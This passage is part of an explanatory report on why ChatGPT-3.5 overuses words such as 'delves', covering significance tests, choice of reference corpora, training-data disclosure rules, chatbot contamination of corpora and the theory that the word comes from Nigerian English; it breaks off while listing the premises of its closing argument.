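A chi-square test compares the counts one would expect if a word were equally common in two collections with the counts researchers actually found. As Bestgen sets out, the null hypothesis is that both collections are random samples from a single population. For two collections of equal size in which a rare word occurs a and b times, the statistic is approximately

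χ² = (a − b)² ÷ (a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose a word occurs at 100 opm in one year of PubMed abstracts and 102 opm in another, and each year has 200 million words. The counts are 20,000 and 20,400, and χ² is 3.96, so a trivial difference of 2% is statistically significant. In two samples of 1.5 million words each, the same rates would give counts of 150 and 153, and χ² would be 0.03.

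Kilgarriff (2005) argues that the null hypothesis is never true of language, because people do not choose words at random, so with enough data the test will always reject it. In *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, Kilgarriff (2010) offers the rule of thumb that a difference counts only if one rate is more than twice the other. All the focal words pass, including "aligns", which rose least, from 1.55 to 5.68 opm in PubMed.

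The test was therefore easy for the 7,300 risers to pass, and most of the selection happened in the percentage ranking and hand review. The test was harder to pass in the much smaller sample of generated abstracts. Some of the 29 risers that dropped out there may be words that ChatGPT overuses but that were too rare for the test to detect.

Another way to measure false alarms is to run the whole procedure on a year when language models could have had almost no effect on the text. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* uses 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, so almost any excess in the 2022 abstracts must come from changing topics, journal formatting or errors in splitting words.

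### How stable the lists are

Juzek repeated the English analysis under different conditions and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| What changed | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompts sent again | 0.995 |
| The random seed (three reruns) | 0.958–0.959 |
| The sample: 20,000 to 500,000 sentences instead of 100,000 | 0.969–0.984 |
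| The window: 10 to 35 tokens instead of 12 | 0.981–0.996 |
| The temperature: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0 | at least 0.976 |
| The system prompt: a minimal one | 0.93 |
| The system prompt: none | 0.90 |

The temperature figure covers only the 200 words the model used most. Of these changes, removing the system prompt, a standing instruction the model reads before the user's request, had the largest effect. It lowered the correlation for Czech to 0.83. Switching to another company's model can change the ranking far more.

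These correlations compare only the order of the words, so they could stay the same even if a lower temperature made the ratio of every overused word more extreme. The highest temperature tested was 0.7, so the results don't cover a temperature of 1. Juzek also cut the sentences the same way in every run, so the reruns share any error this caused, and "additionally" would keep its inflated score.

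Cleaning the PubMed texts may have introduced another shared flaw. Both PubMed studies used an OpenAI model to delete chat phrases such as "Certainly, here is" from the outputs. The model applied the same deletions to the human halves, but Ming and colleagues acknowledge that this cleaning may have left subtle traces.

A comparison with lists from other methods is more informative. Of 291 words on an early list by Kobak and colleagues, Juzek and colleagues found that models overused 240 in their PubMed continuations. They used a generous standard, counting a match if any grammatical variant of the word was overused. But Kobak and colleagues built their list from published abstracts, without any generated text, so sentence cutting and machine cleaning cannot explain the agreement.

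## Choosing text to stand in for the hidden training data

Researchers have to choose their reference corpora partly by guesswork. Disclosure laws in the EU and California help, but only a little.

### What makes a good stand-in

A good reference corpus contains text that the developer probably trained on, or text very much like it. Wikipedia qualifies because it is free to download and developers routinely use it, but a corpus can be in the training data without being representative of it. The Allen Institute for AI released all the training data for the model it describes in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of that model's main pretraining text, so their word rates could differ a lot from those of the rest.

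The stand-in text should also match the genre users ask for, which removes most of the context shift. But the best-matched corpus is usually a tiny part of the training data, most of which comes from a source that usually matches the request badly.

Researchers can get around this by using several corpora. A word's rate in a mix of sources is the average of its rates in the separate sources, weighted by their sizes, so it can't exceed the highest of those rates. If a word stays below 5 occurrences per million words in web pages, books, news and journals, it also stays below that rate in any mix of them. This argument fails if the developer used a source unlike any of the corpora, or picked unusual documents from a familiar source.

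The text should also date from the right years and be large enough to measure how often a rare word appears. Finally, researchers need to know what is in it. Otherwise, someone who finds a word at 4 opm can't tell whether many authors use it or one website repeats it at the bottom of every page.

### The main choices

No single collection has all of these properties.

| Collection | Strengths | Weaknesses |
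|---|---|---|
| PubMed and arXiv abstracts | Same genre as the abstracts in the "delve" studies, with known dates | A very small part of any large training mix |
| Wikipedia | Almost certainly in the training data | One neutral, encyclopedic style |
| News collections | Edited prose with exact dates | House styles, and uncertain presence in the training data |
| Books | Long, varied prose | Copyright keeps most recent books out of public collections |
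| Web crawls | The largest source in known training mixes | Mixed genres, many duplicates, and chatbot text in recent years |
| The Pile and Dolma | Real pretraining sets with documented sources | Another developer's choice of sources |

PubMed covers biomedicine, and arXiv mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. Neither represents the humanities, where "delve" and "intricate" may be more common. Wikipedia's neutral style probably makes these words less frequent, so a low rate there is weaker evidence that they are rare in the training data than a low rate in research abstracts would be.

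Open pretraining sets come closest to the hidden data, because their makers have cleaned and mixed the text much as a commercial developer would. Mahapatra used a sample of 100,000 documents from the Pile as the baseline for every model without public training data, including small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### How much text a rare word requires

Suppose a word's true rate is r opm and a corpus holds M million words. The corpus should contain about r × M occurrences. If these fall independently of one another, the chance of finding none at all is

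P(absent) = e^(−r × M)

A word with a frequency of 1 occurrence per million words (opm) should appear once, on average, in a million-word corpus, but 37% of such corpora will not contain it. At the 0.21 opm that Juzek and Ward found for "delves" in 2020, most corpora of that size would not contain the word.

| Corpus size | Expected uses at 1 opm | Chance of none | Expected uses at 0.21 opm | Chance of none |
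|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 1 | 37% | 0.21 | 81% |
| 10 million words | 10 | 0.005% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 100 million words | 100 | Practically 0 | 21 | Practically 0 |

Measuring a word's rate takes more text than finding the word. With n occurrences, the typical sampling error is about 1/√n of the rate, so an error of 10% requires 100 occurrences. For "delves", at 0.21 occurrences per million words, that takes about 480 million words of text. PubMed, with more than 5 billion words, and English Wikipedia, with about 3.7 billion tokens in the Olmo 3 collection, are both large enough.

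A small corpus can still rule out a high rate. If a word never appears in M million words, its true rate is probably below 3/M opm, because at any higher rate the chance of finding none would be under 5%. A million-word corpus with no "delves" therefore shows that people write the word less often than ChatGPT-3.5, which uses it at 183 opm, though it can't show whether their rate is 0.2 or 2 opm.

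These figures are somewhat optimistic, because occurrences cluster. An author who uses "delves" once may well use it again, and websites copy from one another. If every document that used a word used it exactly twice, a word at 1 opm would be absent from a million-word corpus 61% of the time.

Sampling error affects some published ratios. Mahapatra found about 18 uses of "delve into" in a sample of the Pile, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.36 to 0.95 per million tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's ratio of 178 could therefore be anywhere from about 110 to 300. Mahapatra reports a small standard error for the baselines, but only for features that make up at least 0.01% of tokens, and "delve into" is more than a hundred times rarer than that.

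### What developers disclose

The EU's form would not reveal word frequencies even if every developer filled it in perfectly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lets developers withhold the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets, and only requires them to pick one of three very broad size ranges for all their text. The summary also covers every stage of training together, not just pretraining.

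The form requires developers to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their publicly available data of the same type. If OpenAI applied this rule as written for GPT-6 Astra, Wikipedia and every other public text collection except Common Crawl each made up 3% or less of the public text. That is a good reason to include a web crawl among the reference corpora. Common Crawl may not make up most of the whole mix, though, because the form lists licensed text, synthetic data and pages from OpenAI's own crawler separately.

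Developers are also asked on the form to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. OpenAI instead describes kinds of site, including academic, research and patent repositories, government resources and community sites. The model has therefore probably seen many research abstracts, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what share of the training text they made up. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similarly general. It mentions Common Crawl, technical documentation, reference sites, math sites and "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books.

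Court records give firmer evidence about books. In a 2025 ruling in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. A researcher studying Claude should therefore include books among the reference corpora, but would still have to guess how much weight to give them.

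Many summaries were also slow to appear. After an exhaustive search, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five by January 12, 2026, as reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. It grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's C and D+. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+. The grades reflect how well a summary helps people enforce their rights, such as copyright, but vague summaries also make it harder to choose a corpus.

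None of this helps much with ChatGPT-3.5. The EU rules give developers until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. California's AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*) applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, which includes ChatGPT. According to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, developers must address 12 points, including the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and collection period. The law requires only a "high-level summary", and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a specific dataset in its response.

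OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and dates the start of collection to about 2018. It does not distinguish ChatGPT-3.5 from later models.

More detail is unlikely to come soon. xAI sued to overturn the California law, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets. A judge refused to block the law while the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The case had reached a federal appeals court by July, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief supporting disclosure.

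### How a raw crawl becomes a training mix

Developers drop most of the documents in a raw crawl and repeat others, which changes word rates. Let c(d) be the number of times a word occurs in document d, L(d) the document's length in words, and n(d) the number of copies of the document in the training mix. The word's rate in the mix is

opm = 1,000,000 × Σ n(d) × c(d) ÷ Σ n(d) × L(d)

where both sums run over all the documents the developer collected. If n(d) were the same for every document, it would cancel, and the mix would have the same word rates as the crawl. In practice n(d) is zero for most documents.

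Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed spam, adult content, very short and very long pages, repetitive text and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies cut that to 9.7 billion. This last step can greatly change the count of a rare word. If a podcast blurb containing "delves" appears on a thousand pages, it adds a thousand occurrences to the raw crawl but perhaps only one to the cleaned text.

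They then combined the cleaned web pages with other sources and changed the proportions. To choose the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixes and measured how well each did on benchmarks for skills such as mathematics and coding. The final mix therefore need not resemble English as people write it.

| Source | Share of cleaned text | Share of training mix | Change in share |
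|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | × 0.87 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | × 1.3 |
| Code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% | × 4.7 |
| Math web pages | 0.37% | 2.56% | × 7.0 |
| arXiv papers | 0.23% | 0.86% | × 3.7 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | × 1.1 |

These shifts change most word rates only modestly. For example, a hypothetical word that occurs at 20 opm in academic PDFs and arXiv papers and at 1 opm everywhere else would have an overall rate of 3.0 opm in the cleaned text and 3.7 opm in the training mix.

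The changes within the web pages are larger. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages by topic and quality score, and gave science, mathematics and software much more weight. In one example, the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic's text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times, the most they allowed. Since the mix contains about 0.64 tokens for every token of cleaned text, even a word that occurred only in the most repeated pages would become at most about 11 times as common (7 ÷ 0.64). Reweighting alone therefore can't produce a several-hundredfold excess. The earlier filtering could add to the effect, but only for a word concentrated in the pages that survive.

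The quality scores can also reintroduce the influence of chatbots. Ettinger and colleagues trained the scoring program on examples of good and ordinary text. Of the four collections of good examples, ELI5 contains explanations that people wrote on Reddit, while OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat consist largely of conversations with chatbots. The program calculates its scores from the words on a page, so a page with words that chatbots overuse may well score higher and appear more often in the mix, even if a person wrote it.

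It is unclear how much this raises the rate of "delve", but anyone could count because the data are public. OpenAI could hardly have used ChatGPT conversations this way to select the pretraining data for ChatGPT-3.5, but it could have done so for later models. OpenAI reports that it filters public datasets for quality and removes duplicates, but doesn't explain how.

### Why the reference text should predate ChatGPT

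A reference corpus is supposed to show how people write. If it includes text from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some of the "human" occurrences come from chatbots, and the overuse looks smaller than it is. A researcher who used 2024 PubMed abstracts as the human baseline, with "delves" at 14.38 opm, would conclude that ChatGPT-3.5 uses the word about 13 times as often as people do, instead of about 870 times.

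A little chatbot text is enough to spoil the count of a rare word. Suppose people write "delves" at 0.21 opm and chatbots at 183 opm. If chatbots wrote just 1% of a collection, the word's rate there would be

0.99 × 0.21 + 0.01 × 183 ≈ 2.0 opm

or almost ten times the human rate. For a common word such as "these", 1% of chatbot text would make hardly any difference.

This problem helped end wordfreq, a widely used collection of word frequencies. According to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'*, it covers more than 40 languages and draws on social media, Wikipedia, news, books and web text. Its creator, Speer, explains in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that the data stop in 2021 and will not be extended, partly because the open web, one of its sources, is now full of machine-written text. Speer's example is "delve", whose overall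 frequency ChatGPT had reportedly raised about tenfold.

Speer's other reasons were that Twitter (now X) and Reddit no longer offer their data freely, and that people have come to associate the mass collection of text with AI companies. Speer says, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans."

Carefully chosen sources can have the same problem if they include recent text. The web pages in Olmo 3's training data go up to December 2024, the arXiv papers to April 2023 and the Wikipedia text to March 2023. Stopping at the end of 2021, as wordfreq does, leaves a comfortable margin.

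An early cutoff suits ChatGPT-3.5 but is less suitable for newer models. OpenAI reports that crawling for GPT-6 Astra continued until May 2026, and Anthropic gives March 2024 to July 2026 as the crawling period for Claude Opus 5, so both models probably learned from a good deal of chatbot prose. Text from before 2022 can still show whether a word's overuse could have started with human writing, but estimating how often the word appeared in these models' pretraining data would require a crawl from the same years.

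### Checking a stand-in against the real data

Researchers can test the substitution on models whose training data are public. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, did so in a study of metaphors. They took 15,155 metaphorically used words, each in its sentence, and calculated every word's surprisal in the Pythia models. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

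surprisal(w) = −log p(w | c)

They compared the surprisal with two measures of how rare each word is. The first came from wordfreq, the outside reference corpus here, and the second from counting the words in the Pile text that the models had trained on. If wordfreq is a good substitute, it should predict surprisal about as well as the Pile counts do.

| Pythia model | Correlation with rarity in wordfreq | Correlation with rarity in the training text |
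|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, early in training | 0.885 | 0.953 |
| 70 million parameters, fully trained | 0.572 | 0.606 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.449 | 0.489 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.396 | 0.438 |

The real counts did better every time, but only by 0.03 to 0.04 in the fully trained models. Both correlations were lower in larger models, which fits earlier evidence that larger models depend less on overall frequency and more on context. So for a large chatbot, matching the genre probably matters more than matching the overall word frequencies of the training data.

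Momen and Zarrieß don't correlate the two frequency lists with each other, but their results limit how much the lists can differ. If two rankings correlate with a third at 0.885 and 0.953, their correlation with each other must be at least

0.885 × 0.953 − √((1 − 0.885²) × (1 − 0.953²)) ≈ 0.70

and it could be as high as 0.98. A general word list thus puts words in roughly the same order as the Pile does. Even a small sample gets the order about right. Word counts from the first 2 million tokens of training text predicted how novel people found the metaphors almost as well as counts from all 300 billion, with correlations of 0.626 and 0.633.

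These correlations are encouraging for the method as a whole, but much less so for any one word. They compare the order of thousands of words, most far more common than "delves", and two lists can agree closely on the order while differing tenfold on the frequency of a particular rare word. The Pile and wordfreq also date from about the same time, which makes them more likely to agree.

Mahapatra argues that the Pile can stand in for closed models' training data because baseline rates are similar in scale and order across corpora. That may hold for most of the 24 features in the study, but "delve into" was seven times as common in the Dolma sample as in the Pile sample, too large a difference to be explained by sampling error. With Dolma as the baseline, Llama-3.1-8B's ratio for the phrase would fall from 178 to about 25.

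## ChatGPT's 21 words compared with four corpora and with regional Englishes

Juzek and Ward compared ChatGPT-3.5's rates for the 21 focal words with the rates in PubMed abstracts, arXiv abstracts, a news collection and Wikipedia. Sixteen of the words are at least twice as common in the model's abstracts as in any of the four corpora, and "delves" is 57 times as common. Each of the other five is about as common, or more common, in at least one corpus. Juzek and Ward also looked for the words in regional varieties of English, because a popular theory traces "delve" to Nigeria.

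### The rates in the four corpora

The PubMed rates are averages over all years up to May 2024, and the arXiv rates cover 1986 to August 2024. The news text comes from the Leipzig Corpora Collection, which holds mostly news articles and transcripts from 2005 onward. The Wikipedia text includes the pages where editors discuss changes, which is probably why "I" is more common there (8,042 opm) than in the news (4,715 opm).

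The table gives the rates in opm for 13 of the focal words, with "patients" added for comparison. The last column is ChatGPT's rate divided by the highest of the four corpus rates.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | PubMed | arXiv | News | Wikipedia | ChatGPT ÷ highest corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.17 | 0.32 | 3.20 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 57 |
| advancements | 319.37 | 15.53 | 22.54 | 2.56 | 1.11 | 14 |
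| emphasizing | 138.21 | 9.92 | 10.21 | 2.82 | 2.64 | 14 |
| underscores | 60.39 | 4.91 | 4.95 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 12 |
| intricate | 163.04 | 6.22 | 17.87 | 4.79 | 2.13 | 9.1 |
| groundbreaking | 38.92 | 1.02 | 2.47 | 5.91 | 2.26 | 6.6 |
| delve | 19.46 | 0.98 | 4.07 | 2.23 | 1.21 | 4.8 |
| underscore | 18.12 | 7.91 | 5.17 | 1.53 | 0.72 | 2.3 |
| aligns | 6.71 | 1.89 | 6.68 | 1.32 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| realm | 10.74 | 2.27 | 11.53 | 9.22 | 8.46 | 0.93 |
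| surpassing | 5.37 | 1.51 | 7.61 | 1.66 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| boasts | 5.37 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 14.11 | 1.48 | 0.38 |
| surpasses | 4.03 | 1.04 | 11.16 | 1.14 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| patients | 4,416.82 | 4,775.73 | 48.97 | 131.48 | 23.04 | 0.92 |

The last column is the comparison most favorable to the frequency explanation, because no mix of these four corpora could contain "delves" at more than 3.20 opm.

How much ChatGPT overuses a focal word depends heavily on the baseline. The median word is about 20 times as common in ChatGPT's abstracts as in PubMed, but only about five times as common as in whichever corpus uses it most. That corpus is arXiv for 13 of the 21 words.

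Some of arXiv's lead may come from chatbots. If ChatGPT had written 1% of the arXiv text at its usual rate of "delves", that would account for 1.8 of the word's 3.20 opm. ChatGPT therefore probably uses "delves" more than 57 times as often as human-written arXiv text does. Chatbots may also have raised PubMed's average for the word, which is 0.32 opm, compared with 0.21 opm in 2020.

ChatGPT also favors one form of the verb. "Delves" makes up 84% of its uses of "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving", compared with 39% in arXiv and just under 20% in each of the other three corpora. If the model matched the word frequencies of its training text, it should use the four forms in roughly the same proportions as that text. Genre doesn't explain the difference, since PubMed consists of abstracts too. More likely, the model had a stock opening like "This study delves into".

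### Five words that other corpora use as much

"Boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" are more common in at least one of the four corpora than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "aligns" is equally common in arXiv and the abstracts. Juzek and Ward therefore overstate the difference when they say that ChatGPT's rates for the focal words far exceed those in all four corpora.

The model used each of these words only 6 to 16 times, so its rates are imprecise. Its true rate for "realm" could plausibly be from 6 to 17 opm, so it may use the word less or more than arXiv authors do. Only "boasts" and "surpasses" are clearly more common elsewhere. This is probably because journalists write that a hotel boasts a pool or a team boasts a record, and computer science researchers write in abstracts that a new method surpasses the old ones.

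"Realm" best fits the frequency explanation. It occurs at 8 to 12 opm in arXiv, the news and Wikipedia, but at only 2.27 opm in PubMed. ChatGPT's rate of 10.74 opm is within the range of the first three corpora, so the word may look overused only because ChatGPT was compared with biomedical abstracts.

But even this example fits the strict version of the explanation poorly. In a biomedical abstract, a well-trained model should use "realm" at around 2 opm and "boasts" at around 0.16 opm, but ChatGPT-3.5 used "boasts" 34 times as often as PubMed authors do. If the word's frequency in the news is responsible, the model must have carried news usage into its abstracts. That would be a model error (a base-model gap) rather than a match with its training data.

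Juzek and Ward's prompt asked for an abstract of "a scientific paper" without mentioning biomedicine, but the notes that came with each request described biomedical studies. The model evidently followed the notes, since it used "patients" almost exactly as often as PubMed authors do. PubMed is therefore a closer match to the requested genre than arXiv. Treating arXiv as an equally good match would help explain "realm", "surpasses", "surpassing" and "aligns", but not "boasts", which is rare in both.

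### How topic alone can inflate a ratio

"Patients" also shows that a word can be far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in Wikipedia without being overused. ChatGPT's rate for the word is 192 times Wikipedia's, but medical abstracts are about patients and most encyclopedia articles are not. The ratio for "delves" is 346, less than twice as high, so the Wikipedia comparison alone would be weak evidence that ChatGPT overuses it.

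Switching to PubMed, which matches the model's abstracts in both topic and genre, separates the two words.

| Word | ChatGPT ÷ Wikipedia | ChatGPT ÷ PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| patients | 192 | 0.92 |
| results | 43 | 2.4 |
| underscore | 25 | 2.3 |
| advancements | 288 | 21 |
| intricate | 77 | 26 |
| delves | 346 | 572 |

Compared with medical abstracts instead of Wikipedia, ChatGPT no longer overuses "patients". Its ratio for "advancements" falls from 288 to 21, because biomedical authors use the word 14 times as often as Wikipedia's editors. Its ratio for "delves" rises, because the word is even rarer in medical abstracts than on Wikipedia, so the subject matter doesn't explain why ChatGPT overuses it.

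ChatGPT-3.5 uses the plain word "results" 2.4 times as often as PubMed authors, perhaps only because the summaries it worked from were so short. An excess of that size need not mean much. ChatGPT-3.5 uses "underscore" 2.3 times as often as PubMed authors, so there is little reason to think it especially favors that word. The evidence is much stronger for "underscores", which it uses at 12 times the PubMed rate.

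### The theory that "delve" comes from Nigerian English

PubMed and arXiv pool authors from all over the world. If one country's writers used "delve" heavily, the averages could hide it.

In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that an emailed pitch contained the word "delve", and called this a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians objected. One reply collected by TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, called the word "normal regular parlance in Nigeria". Another user said that people who grow up where English is not spoken often learn it from writing, and so use many "written-first" words.

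About a week later, the journalist Alex Hern offered an explanation in the *Guardian*. The linguist Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes it in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the US. He argued that the workers who trained the models supplied examples in the same kind of English, which produced a system that "writes slightly like an African".

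Hern's theory is about annotators, the workers who write example answers and rate the model's output during post-training. In another version, some regional usages become general because models pretrain on nearly the entire internet. The blog post *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (ayjay, 2025) quotes an article of the same name, which says some people came to accept this explanation.

Only the pretraining version is a form of the frequency explanation. If annotators introduced "delve", the cause is in post-training, even if the word is common in Lagos. Both versions assume that some regional English uses the word unusually often. Evidence against this assumption would weaken both, but confirming it would not show which is right.

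Some African writers instead suggest that ChatGPT's prose resembles that of East and West African writers because both learned from similar texts. Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún, in *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, guesses that Nigerians picked up "delve" from imported print, above all Reader's Digest, and notes that language models also learn from magazines, novels and journals. The Kenyan blogger marcusolang, in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, describes school compositions that earned marks for elaborate vocabulary, and says that models sound similar because they also learned from formal text.

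That claim is about formal writing in general, so the four corpora are relevant to it. "Delves" is very rare in journal abstracts, which are about as formal as prose gets. But abstracts are a poor substitute for the magazines and schoolbooks these writers have in mind.

### How much regional text the pretraining version needs

Simple arithmetic makes the pretraining version hard to believe for "delves". Suppose that writers from one region produced a share s of the pretraining text, and that everyone else used the word at 3.20 opm, the highest rate in the four corpora. For the whole text to average ChatGPT's 183 opm, the region's writers would have to use it at a rate of

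(183 − 3.2 × (1 − s)) ÷ s

| Region's share of the text | Rate of "delves" it would need | One word in every |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 opm | 56 |
| 5% | 3,600 opm | 280 |
| 25% | 720 opm | 1,400 |

If the region's share were 1%, its writers would have to use "delves" almost half as often as PubMed authors use "of". The same formula applies to scientific abstracts alone, with s as the region's share of the abstracts, so even with context shift, the idea fails unless the region wrote a large part of the scientific text.

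The real share of Nigerian text is probably small. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted the American and British forms of 1,813 matched pairs in six public pretraining corpora. American spellings made up 75% of the total in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, 77% in Falcon RefinedWeb, another web collection, and 73% in Wikipedia. Nigerian schools, courts and newspapers inherited British conventions, so most Nigerian text should fall within the roughly one quarter that uses British spellings, along with text from Britain, India, Australia and elsewhere. Even if Nigerians had written that entire quarter, they would have to use "delves" about once every 1,400 words.

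Scholars of world Englishes also believe that models are trained on little formal writing from such countries. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), the linguist Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language, and no longer read as academic prose. Kuteeva concludes that scholars who write in these varieties are underrepresented in the pretraining data.

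This evidence is weaker than the evidence from spelling counts. Formal Nigerian writing looks much like formal writing from anywhere else and is seldom labeled as Nigerian, so a model could have been trained on plenty of it and still associate the phrase "Nigerian English" with Pidgin.

### What regional corpora can detect

Juzek and Ward checked the focal words directly in the International Corpus of English (ICE), a set of comparable collections from many countries. They found no evidence that the words are especially common in any variety of English, and concluded that an excess of one variety in the training data probably doesn't explain the overuse.

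The trouble is the size of the collections. Most of them hold about a million words, which is too few to measure such rare words. Suppose Nigerians use "delve" at 4 opm and Britons at 1 opm. One would expect four uses in the Nigerian collection and one in the British, which gives

χ² = (4 − 1)² ÷ (4 + 1) = 1.8

This is well below the 3.84 needed for significance. With a single British use, the Nigerian collection would need seven uses to reach it, and a couple of authors fond of the word could supply those. ICE is very unlikely to have missed a rate near ChatGPT's 183 opm, but it could easily miss the kind of difference that Hern describes.

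The English-Corpora.org page *Corpora and AI / LLMs* describes GloWbE, a regional corpus about 100 times the size of all of ICE, with 1.9 billion words of web text from 20 English-speaking countries. To find words typical of one country, the site's researchers required at least 60 uses there, in at least 20 different texts. They note that virtually none of their tests would work with ICE. In a million-word collection, a word would need a rate of 60 opm to reach 60 uses, and none of the focal words comes close to that rate in any of the four corpora.

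GloWbE's Nigerian pages would be a good place to count "delve" because they predate ChatGPT by about a decade. They also come from the open web, which makes them better for testing a claim about business English than a collection of news would be.

Ugwuanyi checked Hern's premise against another large corpus, News on the Web (NOW). Between 2018 and 2022, "delve into" occurred 1.47 to 1.69 times per million words. This is in line with the Leipzig news rate of 2.23 per million, which counts "delve" with or without "into". In 2023 the NOW rate for "delve into" rose to 4.68. Malaysia, Hong Kong and India had some of the highest rates, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Ugwuanyi concludes that corpus evidence does not support Hern's claim.

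The ranking is evidence against the claim, but it comes from NOW, a corpus of news, whereas Hern wrote about business English. It also covers text from 2010 onward, including the years since ChatGPT's release, so a country could rank high because its newsrooms started using chatbots early. Ugwuanyi gives the order of the countries but not their rates, so the size of the differences is unclear.

Counts from recent years may also be too low. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher who took part in a discussion published by Ugwuanyi and colleagues, avoids "delve" and "underscore" for fear that reviewers will think a chatbot wrote the text. If many writers do the same, new collections of Nigerian English will understate how common these words were there before 2022.

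One small count supports Hern. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) counted the pairs of adjacent words that contain "delve" in the written part of ICE's Nigerian collection and in a sample of American writing. The Nigerian text had 5 among 400,782 pairs and the American text had 22 among 7,004,385, so the pairs with "delve" were about four times as common in the Nigerian text.

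But almost every use of a word produces two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so five pairs come from only two or three uses. If Nigerians wrote "delve" as often as Americans, a sample of this size would contain two or more uses about one time in eight, and three or more about one time in 40. Chooi considers the word too rare in these samples to support a strong conclusion.

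### Whether annotators passed on their English

The annotator version needs much less text than the pretraining version, because a modest number of examples or ratings can change a model's style. But it also has to explain how the workers' own vocabulary got past the quality rules they worked under. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) found that annotators in India, Kenya, Nigeria and other countries felt constrained by strict rules based on Western norms. Ugwuanyi, who cites their research, says such rules tend to remove the workers' own English from what they produce.

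Chooi looked for signs of Nigerian annotators' influence in two of Meta's models, Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. In March 2024, the data company Scale AI closed its annotation platform to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Chooi thinks Meta very likely used Scale AI, in which case Nigerians may have helped train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1.

Chooi had the base and post-trained versions of both models answer the same prompts, then compared the frequencies of word pairs in their answers with those in the Nigerian and American text. Chooi measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two texts have identical frequencies and 1 when they share no word pairs.

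| Model | Distance from American text | Distance from Nigerian text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

The two base models are in almost the same position, so pretraining didn't make one closer to Nigerian English than the other. After post-training, the difference grew for Llama 2 and shrank for Llama 3.1. Chooi interprets this as Llama 2 moving toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moving away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions after post-training, writing "it is" for "it's", as formal Nigerian writing tends to do.

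The changes are very small, and Llama 2 moved toward Nigerian English only in a relative sense. Post-training took both models further from both kinds of English, but it moved Llama 2 less far from the Nigerian text than from the American. Chooi acknowledges that Meta may have changed other parts of post-training between the two models, including the example answers, and that the Nigerian and American texts differ in subject matter as well as style.

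The comparison provides little support for the annotator version in the case of "delve" itself. The post-trained Llama 2 produced 7 word pairs containing "delve" in about 224,000, and the post-trained Llama 3.1 produced 12 in about 244,000. If Nigerian annotators were the main source of the word, it should have become rarer once they were gone. But these counts are again tiny, and by 2024 Llama 3.1 could also have learned the word from text ChatGPT wrote.

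## How far the inference reaches for closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI can count "delves" in ChatGPT-3.5's training text, so the case against the frequency explanation is an inference from other text. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The word is far rarer in every reference corpus than in the model's output.
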